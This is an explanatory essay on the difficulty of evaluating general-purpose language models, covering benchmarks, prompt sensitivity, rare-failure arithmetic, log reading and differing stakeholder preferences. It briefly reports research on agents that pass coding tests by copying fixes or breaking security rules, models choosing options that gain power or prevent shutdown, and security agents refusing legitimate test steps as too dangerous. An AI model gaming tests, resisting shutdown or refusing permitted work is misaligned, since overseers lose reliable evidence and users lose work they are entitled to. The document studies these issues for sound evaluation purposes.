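# Why general-purpose language models are hard to evaluate, and what reading their logs adds

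## What is being evaluated, and for what purpose?

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that takes text and returns text, and its developer does not offer it for any single fixed task. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use the same model, unmodified, to fix bugs, summarise leases and plan funerals. Evaluating a model means collecting evidence about how it behaves, usually because somebody has to decide whether to buy, release or restrict it. This is fairly simple for many programs, such as spam filters.

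### The easy case

A spam filter sends each incoming email to the inbox or the junk folder. To find out how good its filter is, an office could have staff mark 1,000 recent emails as spam or legitimate, run the filter on them, and compare its decisions with the staff's labels. If 200 of the emails are spam, and the filter catches 190 of them but also junks 4 of the 800 legitimate emails, it has made 14 errors, a rate of 1.4%.

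A lost invoice does more harm than an unwanted advert, so the office may want to give the 4 errors of the first kind more weight than the 10 of the second. It should also repeat the test from time to time, because spammers change their wording. Still, the office has almost everything it needs. It knows what kind of input to expect. There are only two possible outputs, and staff will nearly always agree on which was right. Everybody knew both kinds of error before the test began. Next month's emails should be much like last month's, so 1.4% is a reasonable forecast of the error rate.

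None of these conditions holds for a general-purpose language model. The input can be nearly anything. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by topic. The tool found conversations about dream interpretation, soccer analysis and crossword hints, as well as the expected programming questions.

The output is also open-ended. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates closed-ended tasks, where the system picks from a fixed set of options, from open-ended ones, where it has to produce something new. Spam filtering is closed-ended, while writing a letter of condolence is open-ended. Many different letters could be good, so no answer key could list them all. Readers will also disagree about which letters are good, since a short, plain one may strike one reader as dignified and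 another as cold. A language model can also make errors that a spam filter can't, such as flattering its user or inventing a court case, and people keep finding kinds of error that nobody had anticipated.

These difficulties arise when a developer offers the same language model for everything at once, not from the technology itself. If someone instructed the model to read emails and answer only "spam" or "not spam", the office could test it exactly as it tested its old filter.

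### Some terms, with examples

A *prompt* is the text a model receives before it answers, including any earlier turns of the conversation. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) includes a typical test prompt, a multiple-choice question with four options. It asks what the body's ability to maintain its normal state is called, and the correct answer is "homeostasis".

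That question comes from MMLU, a *benchmark*, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including anatomy.

A *grader* labels the answers, and it can be a person, an ordinary program or another language model. A few lines of code are enough to grade the anatomy question, but even simple code can fail. When Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) ran a set of multiple-choice science questions for *HELM Capabilities*, some models put the right letter in bold type or left stray characters around it. The official answer-checking code did not recognise those replies, and the team had to change the code. Free text needs a different kind of grader. For example, one task in the same collection is to write a table comparing the digital economies of Hungary and Indonesia. Three language models score each reply against a checklist, which includes whether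 the reply contains such a table, and the benchmark takes the average.

An *agent* is a language model that works through many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) runs agents on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 computer-security puzzles that each require finding a hidden string of text. The model writes a command, a computer runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the agent submits the right string or reaches its usage limit.

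The *log* is the stored record of all this. For the Cybench agents, it holds the instructions, every command and what the computer returned, the model's written reasoning where available, and details such as times and error codes. A *transcript* is the part of a log that covers one conversation or one attempt at a task. Dubois and colleagues ran each of the 40 puzzles ten times, which produced 400 transcripts.

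### What people want to decide

People pay for evaluations because they have a decision to make, most often which model to use. Xu and colleagues built their 2025 leaderboard partly to help outside users choose. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first, with a mean score of 0.679 over five tests, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.674. But Gemini came first on only one of the five tests, and DeepSeek v3, which ranked third overall, was best at dialogue. A firm that picked the overall winner to chat with customers would have chosen a model whose lead came from competition mathematics.

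In the study behind *Beyond One Output* (2026), some people who build things with language models complained that they had no straightforward way to tell how well a model was doing at their own task. Accuracy on existing benchmarks did not tell them this. But participants who wanted to improve a model's general accuracy, with no particular use in mind, found the standard tests good enough.

A developer, by contrast, has to decide whether to release a new model at all. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that a laboratory making this decision needs to know how the model is likely to behave in real use as well as what it can do. In the research paper on the same work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues say that most tests before release are poor evidence of how a model will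 behave in real use, because they cover too little, do not resemble real use, and are easy to recognise as tests.

Regulators want to know where to step in. Carro and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act builds benchmarks into several key provisions, so a test score can have legal consequences.

These groups cannot always share a test, for two reasons that Manheim gives in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. A test is no longer good evidence of a model's ability once the developer has trained the model for it. And an auditor may have to keep a test secret so that developers cannot cheat, which makes it harder for the public to check the auditor. Manheim also points out that a result that changes nobody's behaviour has, in a formal sense, no value.

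The score matters less than what someone can infer from it about future use. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide that inference into steps, from the score to a real capability, then to usefulness in practice, and then to safe deployment. An agent that passes a bug-fixing test may have understood the bug, or it may have copied the finished repair from the project's version history. If it did understand the bug, it may still have written code that no colleague could maintain. And if the code is fine, the agent may have broken a security rule while writing it. The agent passes the test in all of these cases. The office with the spam filter also makes an inference, but only from last month's emails to next month's.

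### Listing first, testing second

Evaluators usually decide what to test for and then build the tests. This is *top-down evaluation*. The most thorough early attempt to do it for language models was Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which a group at Stanford University released in November 2022.

Earlier benchmarks were mostly collections of whatever datasets already existed. Liang and colleagues instead started by listing what there was to evaluate. They defined a scenario as a combination of a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English. They drew their tasks from the subject tracks of a major 2022 conference on language processing, keeping those that users encounter directly, such as question answering and summarisation. Then they listed qualities one might want from a model besides accuracy, such as calibration (whether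 its confidence matches how often it is right) and robustness (whether it copes with things like typing errors).

This produced a grid of 112 cells, with 16 core scenarios and 7 metrics. The team measured 98 of the cells, or 87.5%. They also added 26 scenarios for particular skills and risks, such as disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text, and tested 30 models on the full set.

The grid made models easier to compare. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and the original papers on two well-known models had no datasets in common, so nobody could compare them. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. In some cases, the extra metrics also showed weaknesses that accuracy alone would have missed. One very large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA answered questions about stories with 72.6% accuracy, the third-best result, but its accuracy fell to 38.9%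 when the researchers introduced small disturbances into the text.

Writing the list first also makes some of the gaps visible. Liang and colleagues could specify what they had left out, including clinical, financial, educational and customer-service text, every language except English, and the use of models for fraud. But this works only for gaps that somebody has thought of. The HELM team acknowledged that no one could conceive of the full range of tasks before the technology that suggests them exists. Their own timing is an example, since they set dialogue aside for a companion study and published just before ChatGPT made conversation the way most people encounter language models.

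### What became of HELM

Running the full grid took over 17 million queries. A year later, in *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) called the original "quite heavyweight" and cut it down. They dropped the robustness and fairness tests because those scores had mostly risen and fallen with accuracy. They also dropped calibration because commercial access to many newer models no longer includes the probabilities needed to compute it. By 2025 the main successor, HELM Capabilities, had five scenarios, with one main score for each and a single average for ranking models.

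Other parts of the project split off into specialised leaderboards. *HELM Safety* (Stanford CRFM, 2024) tried to bring order to safety evaluation. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but by March 2024 they had used only 12 of them on the leading models. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) combined seven existing benchmarks for Arabic, one of the languages missing from the first grid.

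Then, on June 1, 2026, the project stopped growing. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available but add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. People have mostly given up trying to put everything that matters in one table, but top-down evaluation continues. The same notice directs users to other open-source tools for running benchmarks, and Kirgis and colleagues observe that benchmark scores still influence decisions about release, funding and deployment.

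### Reading first, naming second

In *bottom-up analysis*, researchers start from records of what a model did and form their categories from what they find there, rather than choosing the categories first. Anthropic's tool for this, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, sorts real conversations by topic. Anthropic says this can reveal things nobody was looking for, whereas ordinary safety tests, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), depend on knowing in advance what to look for. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a method that searches a body of text for features where one model predicts the words better than another does, without fixing the subject areas beforehand.

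The Cybench agents, for example, scored lower than expected, so Dubois and colleagues read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several cases the agent had declined to carry out key steps, often describing them as too dangerous. Refusal and inability both score as a fail, but anyone judging the risk would want to know whether the agent was unwilling to attack a computer or unable to.

After finding refusals by reading the logs, the team set out to build an automatic detector for them. So the two approaches support each other, and a category found in the logs can soon become a designed test. The HELM team had also made this possible by publishing every prompt and reply. A year later, in HELM Lite, they advised readers always to look at the full replies as well as the scores.

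How much weight each approach deserves depends on how serious three difficulties are. First, people can send a general-purpose model almost any text, so any set of test prompts covers only a small part of the inputs it will receive. Second, the people who use the model, pay for it or are affected by it want different things from it, so no single standard of a good answer will suit them all. Third, the model can fail in ways nobody anticipated, so a list of known failures will always be incomplete.

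## How much can a test set say about free-text use?

A score on test prompts is informative about other prompts only if there is reason to expect the model to handle them similarly. With free text, four things weaken that expectation. There are far too many possible prompts to test, nobody knows before release which ones people will send, small changes in wording can change the answer, and the user's message is often only a small part of what the model receives. The number of possible prompts matters much less than the other three, though people tend to treat all four as one problem.

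### The number of possible prompts

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible strings of 20 tokens. A computer that had tried a trillion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than 10^30.

The huge number of possible inputs is weak evidence that a language model is hard to test. Most of them are nonsense that nobody will ever type. A program that adds two 50-digit numbers also has about 10^100 possible inputs, but a few hundred well-chosen sums would convince most people that it works, because the program does the same thing to every input. The office's spam filter could also receive any text, but it was easy to test because the sample came from the office's own mail.

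A language model has no single rule to check in this way, and a model that nobody has used yet has no equivalent of last month's mail. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Assessing Large Language Models*, Saffron Huang points out that millions of users can find uses that a small group of testers would never think to try.

### What people actually send

Published results for early language models usually came from prompts that experts had chosen and refined. For *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2022), Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues had ordinary people write the prompts instead. They asked 36 volunteers to get GPT-3, then a state-of-the-art model, to do four everyday tasks: working out a discounted price, writing to a customer about an investment, suggesting a recipe from a list of ingredients, and writing a song for a two-year-old. Each volunteer wrote a prompt for each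 of three versions of every task, for 432 prompts in all. Another 34 people did the same tasks without the model.

The researchers timed every step, including thinking of a prompt, finding the answer in the model's output and judging its quality. In three of the four tasks, using GPT-3 took longer than working unaided, and for the song there was no clear difference. The results were no better either. On a scale from 0 (most useful) to 1 (least useful), GPT-3's discount calculations averaged 0.61, while people who did the sums themselves rated their own answers at 0.31. For recipes and songs, the two groups' ratings were equal. A third of the prompts for the customer email left out information the model needed.

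The missing information was a fault in the prompts, so replacing GPT-3, which is long obsolete, with a better model doesn't automatically remove it. The same fault appears in recent work on coding agents. People may be generous when they rate their own work, though.

The standard tests for coding agents, the SWE-bench family, take their tasks from bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These tend to be long and orderly. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 1,229 of them with 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. Of the real requests, 88% only stated the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark's. The real requests were also mostly casual in tone (87%), while the benchmark's were mostly formal (94%).

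To see whether this matters, the team rewrote the descriptions of 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the real ones, cutting and rephrasing them but leaving the underlying job unchanged. All seven models did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, though the gaps in the middle of the table were small. Missing content hurt performance, while casual wording by itself made little difference. For bug fixes, stating what the program should have done raised success by 8 points, but including steps to reproduce the bug had no measurable benefit. The loss in practice may be smaller than 6.4 points, since a real developer can answer a question or correct the agent, and this test allowed only one message.

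Artificial prompts can also misrepresent real use even when they look about right on average. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 real queries to a Danish search-and-answer system with 1,000 keyword queries written by a language model. The real queries averaged 7.0 words and the artificial ones 6.5, but 8.8% of the real queries were a single word, compared with 0.2% of the artificial ones. Only 21.0% of the real queries were well-formed sentences. Benchmarks can also omit whole kinds of work. According to *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025), benchmarks at the time did not measure reviewing someone's work or putting data into a structure, two of six common uses.

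After release, a developer can look at what people send, but the mix of requests keeps changing. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users hardly changed their habits, but new users arrived who wanted different things. Even a perfect record of what a small group of early users does is therefore poor evidence about who will come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also describes a broader range of tasks over time and a more diverse group of users.

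Outside researchers mostly can't see company records, so many rely on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their data. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat overrepresents expert users and contains many automated requests that follow a template. Near the end of the period they studied, 55.3% of WildChat conversations asked for text generation, nearly five times the share at Bing Copilot. A test set built from WildChat therefore has real prompts, but from an unusual set of people.

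### The same question in other words

Even if a test set has the right topics in the right proportions, the wording of its prompts can change the result. Researchers reported in 2021 that small changes to the structure of a prompt could shift performance by up to 30%. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes a 30-point shift from changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt.

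Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions around each question. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of a model called Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under a common automatic method, which uses the probability the model assigns to each answer option and ignores what it would write. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation in accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

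However, when people checked a sample of the answers by hand, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 versions. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the wording. The overall score hardly changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others. That is acceptable for a company comparing two models, but a person who asks a single question may get a wrong answer because of how they worded it.

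Hua and colleagues changed only the surrounding instructions, whereas Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves in *The Wording Effect*. One language model wrote the rewordings, for example by making a question more polite or setting it on a farm. A second model threw out any that changed the correct answer, and a third marked the replies. Eight fairly small open models answered 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. One of them, Phi-4, scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its score drops to 38.2% if a problem counts only when the model gets every version right, and rises to 99.2% if one correct version is enough.

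A worst-case figure as low as 38.2% is compatible with decent performance on any particular wording. A model that got each of 20 rewordings right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The effects of each kind of rewording are more useful to look at. Across all the models and benchmarks, adding white space made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, and turning a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. Chance variation between runs can't explain these changes, because the researchers used a setting that removes it.

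There is some reason to doubt the larger figure. In the researchers' example, a problem about the thickness of four books becomes a series of questions, and Phi-4 replies that it does not have enough information. The abridged version they print contains none of the measurements. If the full version lacks them too, Phi-4 was right and the model that checked the rewordings was wrong to accept this one. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked the rewordings or the marking. When they put other models in those roles, the average share of problems on which some rewording turned a correct answer wrong was still large, though it fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%.

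Rankings may be more stable than scores. Paraphrasing the questions lowered the accuracy of the 34 models in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) but left their order much the same. But when a language model grades the answers, the wording of its instructions can change the ranking. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a grader on four models, using five versions of its instructions. When the grader judged whether factual answers were correct, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, depending on the version. Replacing rigid scoring with a language model therefore removes one source of instability but can introduce another.

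Even the same prompt can produce different answers, because chatbots normally choose each token partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. They found that many prompts had a small chance of producing something harmful, including prompts that the model refused on most attempts. If a prompt produces a bad answer 1% of the time, a test that tries it once will miss the problem 99 times in 100. If 10,000 people send that prompt, about 100 will get a bad answer.

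### Everything else the model receives

The model receives the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation and usually a *system prompt* (standing instructions from the company that runs the product). It may also receive notes saved from earlier chats. An agent also receives the web pages, files or error messages its tools return. Any of these can change the answer. An evaluator who tests 1,000 messages without this context has tried each in only one setting. Testing each message with every combination of 100 system prompts and ten conversation histories would take a million runs.

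Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. Then they gave the model under test multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase its power or prevent people from shutting it down. They wanted to predict whether one system prompt among tens of thousands would lead the model to choose the bad option when none of the first few hundred had. Their forecasts of the highest probability of that choice were off by 0.14 on average. The questions were artificial and had only two options each, so the result may not carry over to open conversation, but the system prompts were ordinary ones that a business might write and were not designed to provoke bad behaviour.

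OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* says that some risks become clear only over time, through subtle signals spread across several messages. A test made of single messages can't contain such a case, and taking the test from real conversations doesn't necessarily help. WildBench, a benchmark that draws on over a million chat logs, includes conversation histories, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that it still scores only a single response.

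Another drawback of recorded histories is that the replies in them came from an older model. The user might have reacted differently to a new model, and developers can't avoid this problem when they use the new model to resample real conversations.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfect random sample of real use gives little information about rare events unless it is very large. Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3 (ln 20 ≈ 2.996). So if a tester sees no failures in *n* conversations, 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have made that result less than 5% likely.

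| Conversations tested, with no failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

A large service could plausibly handle a hundred million conversations a day. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report, cites a company figure of more than 3 billion ChatGPT messages a day at a time when the service had about 700 million users. Even at 30 messages each, that would be more than 100 million conversations.

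At 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 1,000 cases a day, yet a test of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly miss it. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 9.5% chance of including it (1 − e^(−0.1)), and a 95% chance would take about 30 million. That failure would still occur about ten times a day, which matters little for garbled recipes but a great deal for usable chemical weapon instructions.

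The bound holds only if the tested conversations are independent random draws from the usage distribution, and benchmarks almost never meet this condition. If researchers write 1,000 prompts and see no failures, they have no upper bound on the failure rate in real use, because the prompts people send may be the ones that fail. Twenty rewordings of each of 50 problems are not 1,000 independent samples. If the mix of users changes, the bound still applies only to the old mix.

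The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. False alarms can also make real failures hard to find. If 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a failure, a million conversations contain about ten, and a grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 would add about 1,000 false alarms.

Jones and colleagues try to use smaller samples. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that it produces a harmful reply, rather than recording only whether it failed. They can sample many replies or, with less computation, calculate the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply. They convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest. According to extreme value theory, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given high score should fall roughly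 in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line and extend it to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value.

That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, although a factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether to release a model. The method also depends on the same condition as the 3/*n* rule. The small and large sets came from the same source, and a language model wrote the prompts in both. The experiments didn't cover real attackers, who change their approach when a model refuses, or customers, who find new uses. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six.

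Evaluators could also search for failures rather than wait for them to turn up. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of building a sampler that produces realistic examples of a model's rare behaviours, such as swearing or switching language. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which collects real examples by sampling from the original model and then trains on them. At least among these methods, the best way to find more examples of a rare failure is to start with some that ordinary sampling has already found.

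### Does real use cluster in a few tasks?

All this may seem too pessimistic, since people mostly ask for the same few things. Hicke and Tomlinson sorted Bing Copilot conversations by nine purposes, and three of them (looking up facts, gathering information on more complex questions, and generating text) made up 81% at the start of the period and 80% at the end, although the balance among the three changed. A few hundred examples of each would represent a large part of what people did with the chatbot.

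The objection is mostly right about average quality. A random sample of 1,000 conversations is enough to estimate the share of satisfactory answers to within about 3 percentage points, whether the service has a million users or a billion. Changes in use may also change the average only slightly. For example, a model that handled 95% of factual lookups, 80% of more complex questions and 70% of writing tasks well would average 91% across the three with the Copilot mix of April 2024, and 88% with the September mix.

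*K-Bench* (2026) describes two benchmarks built from modest samples of real requests. WildBench has 1,024 tasks, and RealClawBench has 281, taken from sessions between developers and coding agents. The best of 14 models solved 65.8% of the RealClawBench tasks. Such sets can be very useful for comparing models, but neither is a random sample of use. WildBench's builders picked challenging tasks, and RealClawBench includes only sessions whose results a program can check. A model that fails a third of these tasks might therefore fail a much larger or smaller share of requests in practice.

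Clustering helps much less with rare harm, because a common category can contain requests with very different risks. Asking for a train time and asking how much of a medicine would be fatal are both factual lookups. A test set with plenty of lookups could easily have no questions about fatal doses.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that conversations raising concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are extremely rare, and that small differences in how the company measures them can greatly change the numbers it reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives OpenAI's estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures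 describe the users' condition and don't measure how well the model responded.

A random sample of 1,000 weekly users would include nobody with signs of psychosis or mania about half the time. If the model responded badly to one in 100 people in this group, that would be 5,600 people a week, but an evaluator would need a random sample of about 430,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these 5,600. If the evaluator sampled only from this group, 300 users would be enough. But to draw that sample, the evaluator would already have to know that these users need separate attention and have a reliable way to find their conversations.

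## Whose idea of a good answer should the test use?

Suppose a city puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about benefits, and a woman writes that her food benefit did not arrive this month. She probably wants a short reply that tells her how to get the money before the weekend. A caseworker might want the assistant to ask first whether she missed a renewal form, since she can fix that herself. A legal aid lawyer might want it to mention her right to appeal and the deadline, even if most people in her position never need either. The official in charge may want it to say only what the city's published rules support. A reply with enough detail for the lawyer would probably be longer than the woman wants.

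To test the assistant, somebody has to decide what counts as a good reply, and these four people would decide differently. They are all *stakeholders*, meaning people who use, deploy, oversee, pay for or are affected by a model. Some stakeholders never open the chat, such as the city's purchasing department, which has to choose a supplier, or a regulator, which may need to check that disabled applicants get the same help as everyone else. The advice can also affect third parties, such as a flatmate whose income the claimant has to declare, and sometimes what the user wants would harm them.

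Some questions have a right answer, whoever is grading. SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme, has different rules in different states. Willison (2025), in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals*, quotes an example from Guarino, who builds tests of language models on SNAP. All applicants in Texas face asset limits, while the vast majority in California do not, so an assistant that gives a Californian the Texas rule is wrong.

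Even a factual test can be cruder than it looks. *Building a SNAP LLM Eval Part 1*, by Propel, a company that makes an app for SNAP recipients, includes a short program that asks a model for the maximum benefit for one person and passes any reply containing "$292". It would also pass a reply saying that the maximum used to be $292. Carro and colleagues warn against confusing a criterion, such as correctness, with the metric that stands in for it, such as the presence of a particular number. Propel also writes that defining "good" is usually harder than people expect, and that accuracy is only part of it.

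### What an average hides

Suppose the city tries two models on 10,000 claimants, of whom 8,000 speak mainly English and 2,000 mainly another language. It asks each claimant whether the advice was satisfactory.

| | Satisfied English speakers (of 8,000) | Satisfied speakers of other languages (of 2,000) | All satisfied claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6,400 (80%) | 1,600 (80%) | 8,000 (80%) |
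| Model B | 7,200 (90%) | 800 (40%) | 8,000 (80%) |

Each model averages 80% and leaves 2,000 people dissatisfied. Of those, 400 are from the smaller group with model A, compared with 1,200 with model B. If claimants voted for whichever model was more likely to satisfy them, model B would win with 80% of the vote. If the city cared most about the group with the worst service, it would pick model A. More data would not settle the choice, because the disagreement is about fairness.

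Model B is also riskier if the city's population changes. If speakers of other languages grew to 30% of claimants, model B's average would fall to 75%, while model A's would stay at 80%.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recorded who was rating the models as well as what they preferred, which makes it possible to measure how much groups differ. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, all of them now old. Beforehand, the participants rated how much they cared about various qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that facts, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages between 86 and 89. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26, compared with 14 to 16 for the other qualities. All the participants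 spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the world as a whole may disagree more than they did.

A newer and much larger study comes from Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online research. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the UK and the US compared 28 models. Participants picked their own topics and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they chose the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities.

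People's preferences differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A city that had young staff try out the models could easily pick one that its older residents like less than other models.

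These shifts in rank may exaggerate how much people disagree. Petrova and colleagues could not statistically separate many of the lower-ranked models, and a slight difference in taste can move a model several places when the models are that close. The overall winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also came first among the older groups in both countries. The average was a decent guide in this case for someone who only wants to pick the most popular model.

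Ratings of particular qualities can also differ a lot between groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Black participants rated replies as 58% more sensitive than white participants did, and people aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6% less helpful than younger people did. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe changes in the odds of a higher rating, not distances on the rating scale. If a city wants to filter out toxic replies, a panel of men might still set a different threshold from a panel of women.

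People who write prompts in different languages can prefer opposite models. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous replies. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted its votes by the language of the prompt. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two different language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, would prefer opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs, this happened 42% to 47% of the time. For instance, non-English groups clearly preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 in its thinking mode, although the Claude model was stronger overall. Typical pairs would show less disagreement.

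Khalaf and colleagues also give an artificial example of how pooling can hide strong preferences. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each time by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If the groups are equal in size, models 1 and 3 tie in the pooled votes, even though each group strongly prefers one of them.

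Their remedy is to choose a mixture of models instead of a single winner. They score each mixture by its worst result against any rival model in any group, then pick the mixture with the highest score. In the example, that mixture sends two thirds of requests to model 1 and one third to model 2. It wins at least 40% of comparisons against any rival in both languages, whereas model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. On the LMArena votes, the usual method sent every request to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the new one spread requests over four models. This improved results for the worst-served groups and slightly lowered them for the best-served.

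This would be awkward for a city, because two claimants with the same question could get different advice by chance. If the city knows which language a claimant is writing in, it could use the model that works best in that language. But the method does show that averaging isn't the only way to combine people's preferences.

Two features of these studies make them less useful for judging advice. First, the replies people choose between may be too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that models produce similar answers by default, so raters have little chance to show that they want different things. Its researchers generated more varied replies, and at least ten people rated the replies to each of 2,582 prompts.

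The other is that people can like an answer that is wrong. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier research in which human feedback underrepresented factual errors and favoured assertive text. In their own study, 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% of the overall verdicts. Most of the conversations were ordinary requests for information, which gave the models few chances to do anything untrustworthy. A claimant who is confidently but wrongly told that she qualifies will be satisfied until her claim is rejected, so the city can't check whether the advice is correct by asking claimants whether they liked it.

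### People often don't know until they see it

Instead of asking people to rate replies, the city could ask each group to write down what it wants, then turn the answers into a test. There is fairly good evidence that this doesn't work very well.

Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who build products with language models try to write tests. The tests were for a model that had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence describing each one. The participants had up to 40 minutes with a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria and wrote automatic checks for them. They marked the model's outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and EvalGen kept the checks that agreed best with their marks.

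The participants' criteria kept changing as they marked, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and five reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two people at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One of them also admitted to giving bad marks to outputs they thought were fine, just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

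People also meant different things by the same words. Everybody wanted the model not to extract hashtags. One participant meant that if a tweet said "#Nike", the model should leave out Nike entirely, while another was happy for it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so the check matched only the second person's marks. At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the checks agreed with their marks, and their ratings ranged from 1 to 6.

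Nine people is a small sample, and all of them were experienced developers, so the study doesn't directly show what claimants or lawyers would do. A lawyer who has handled benefit appeals for 20 years may have more settled criteria than a programmer looking at tweets. But if experts in language models can't say in advance what they want from such a simple task, most claimants probably couldn't do it for advice about their income.

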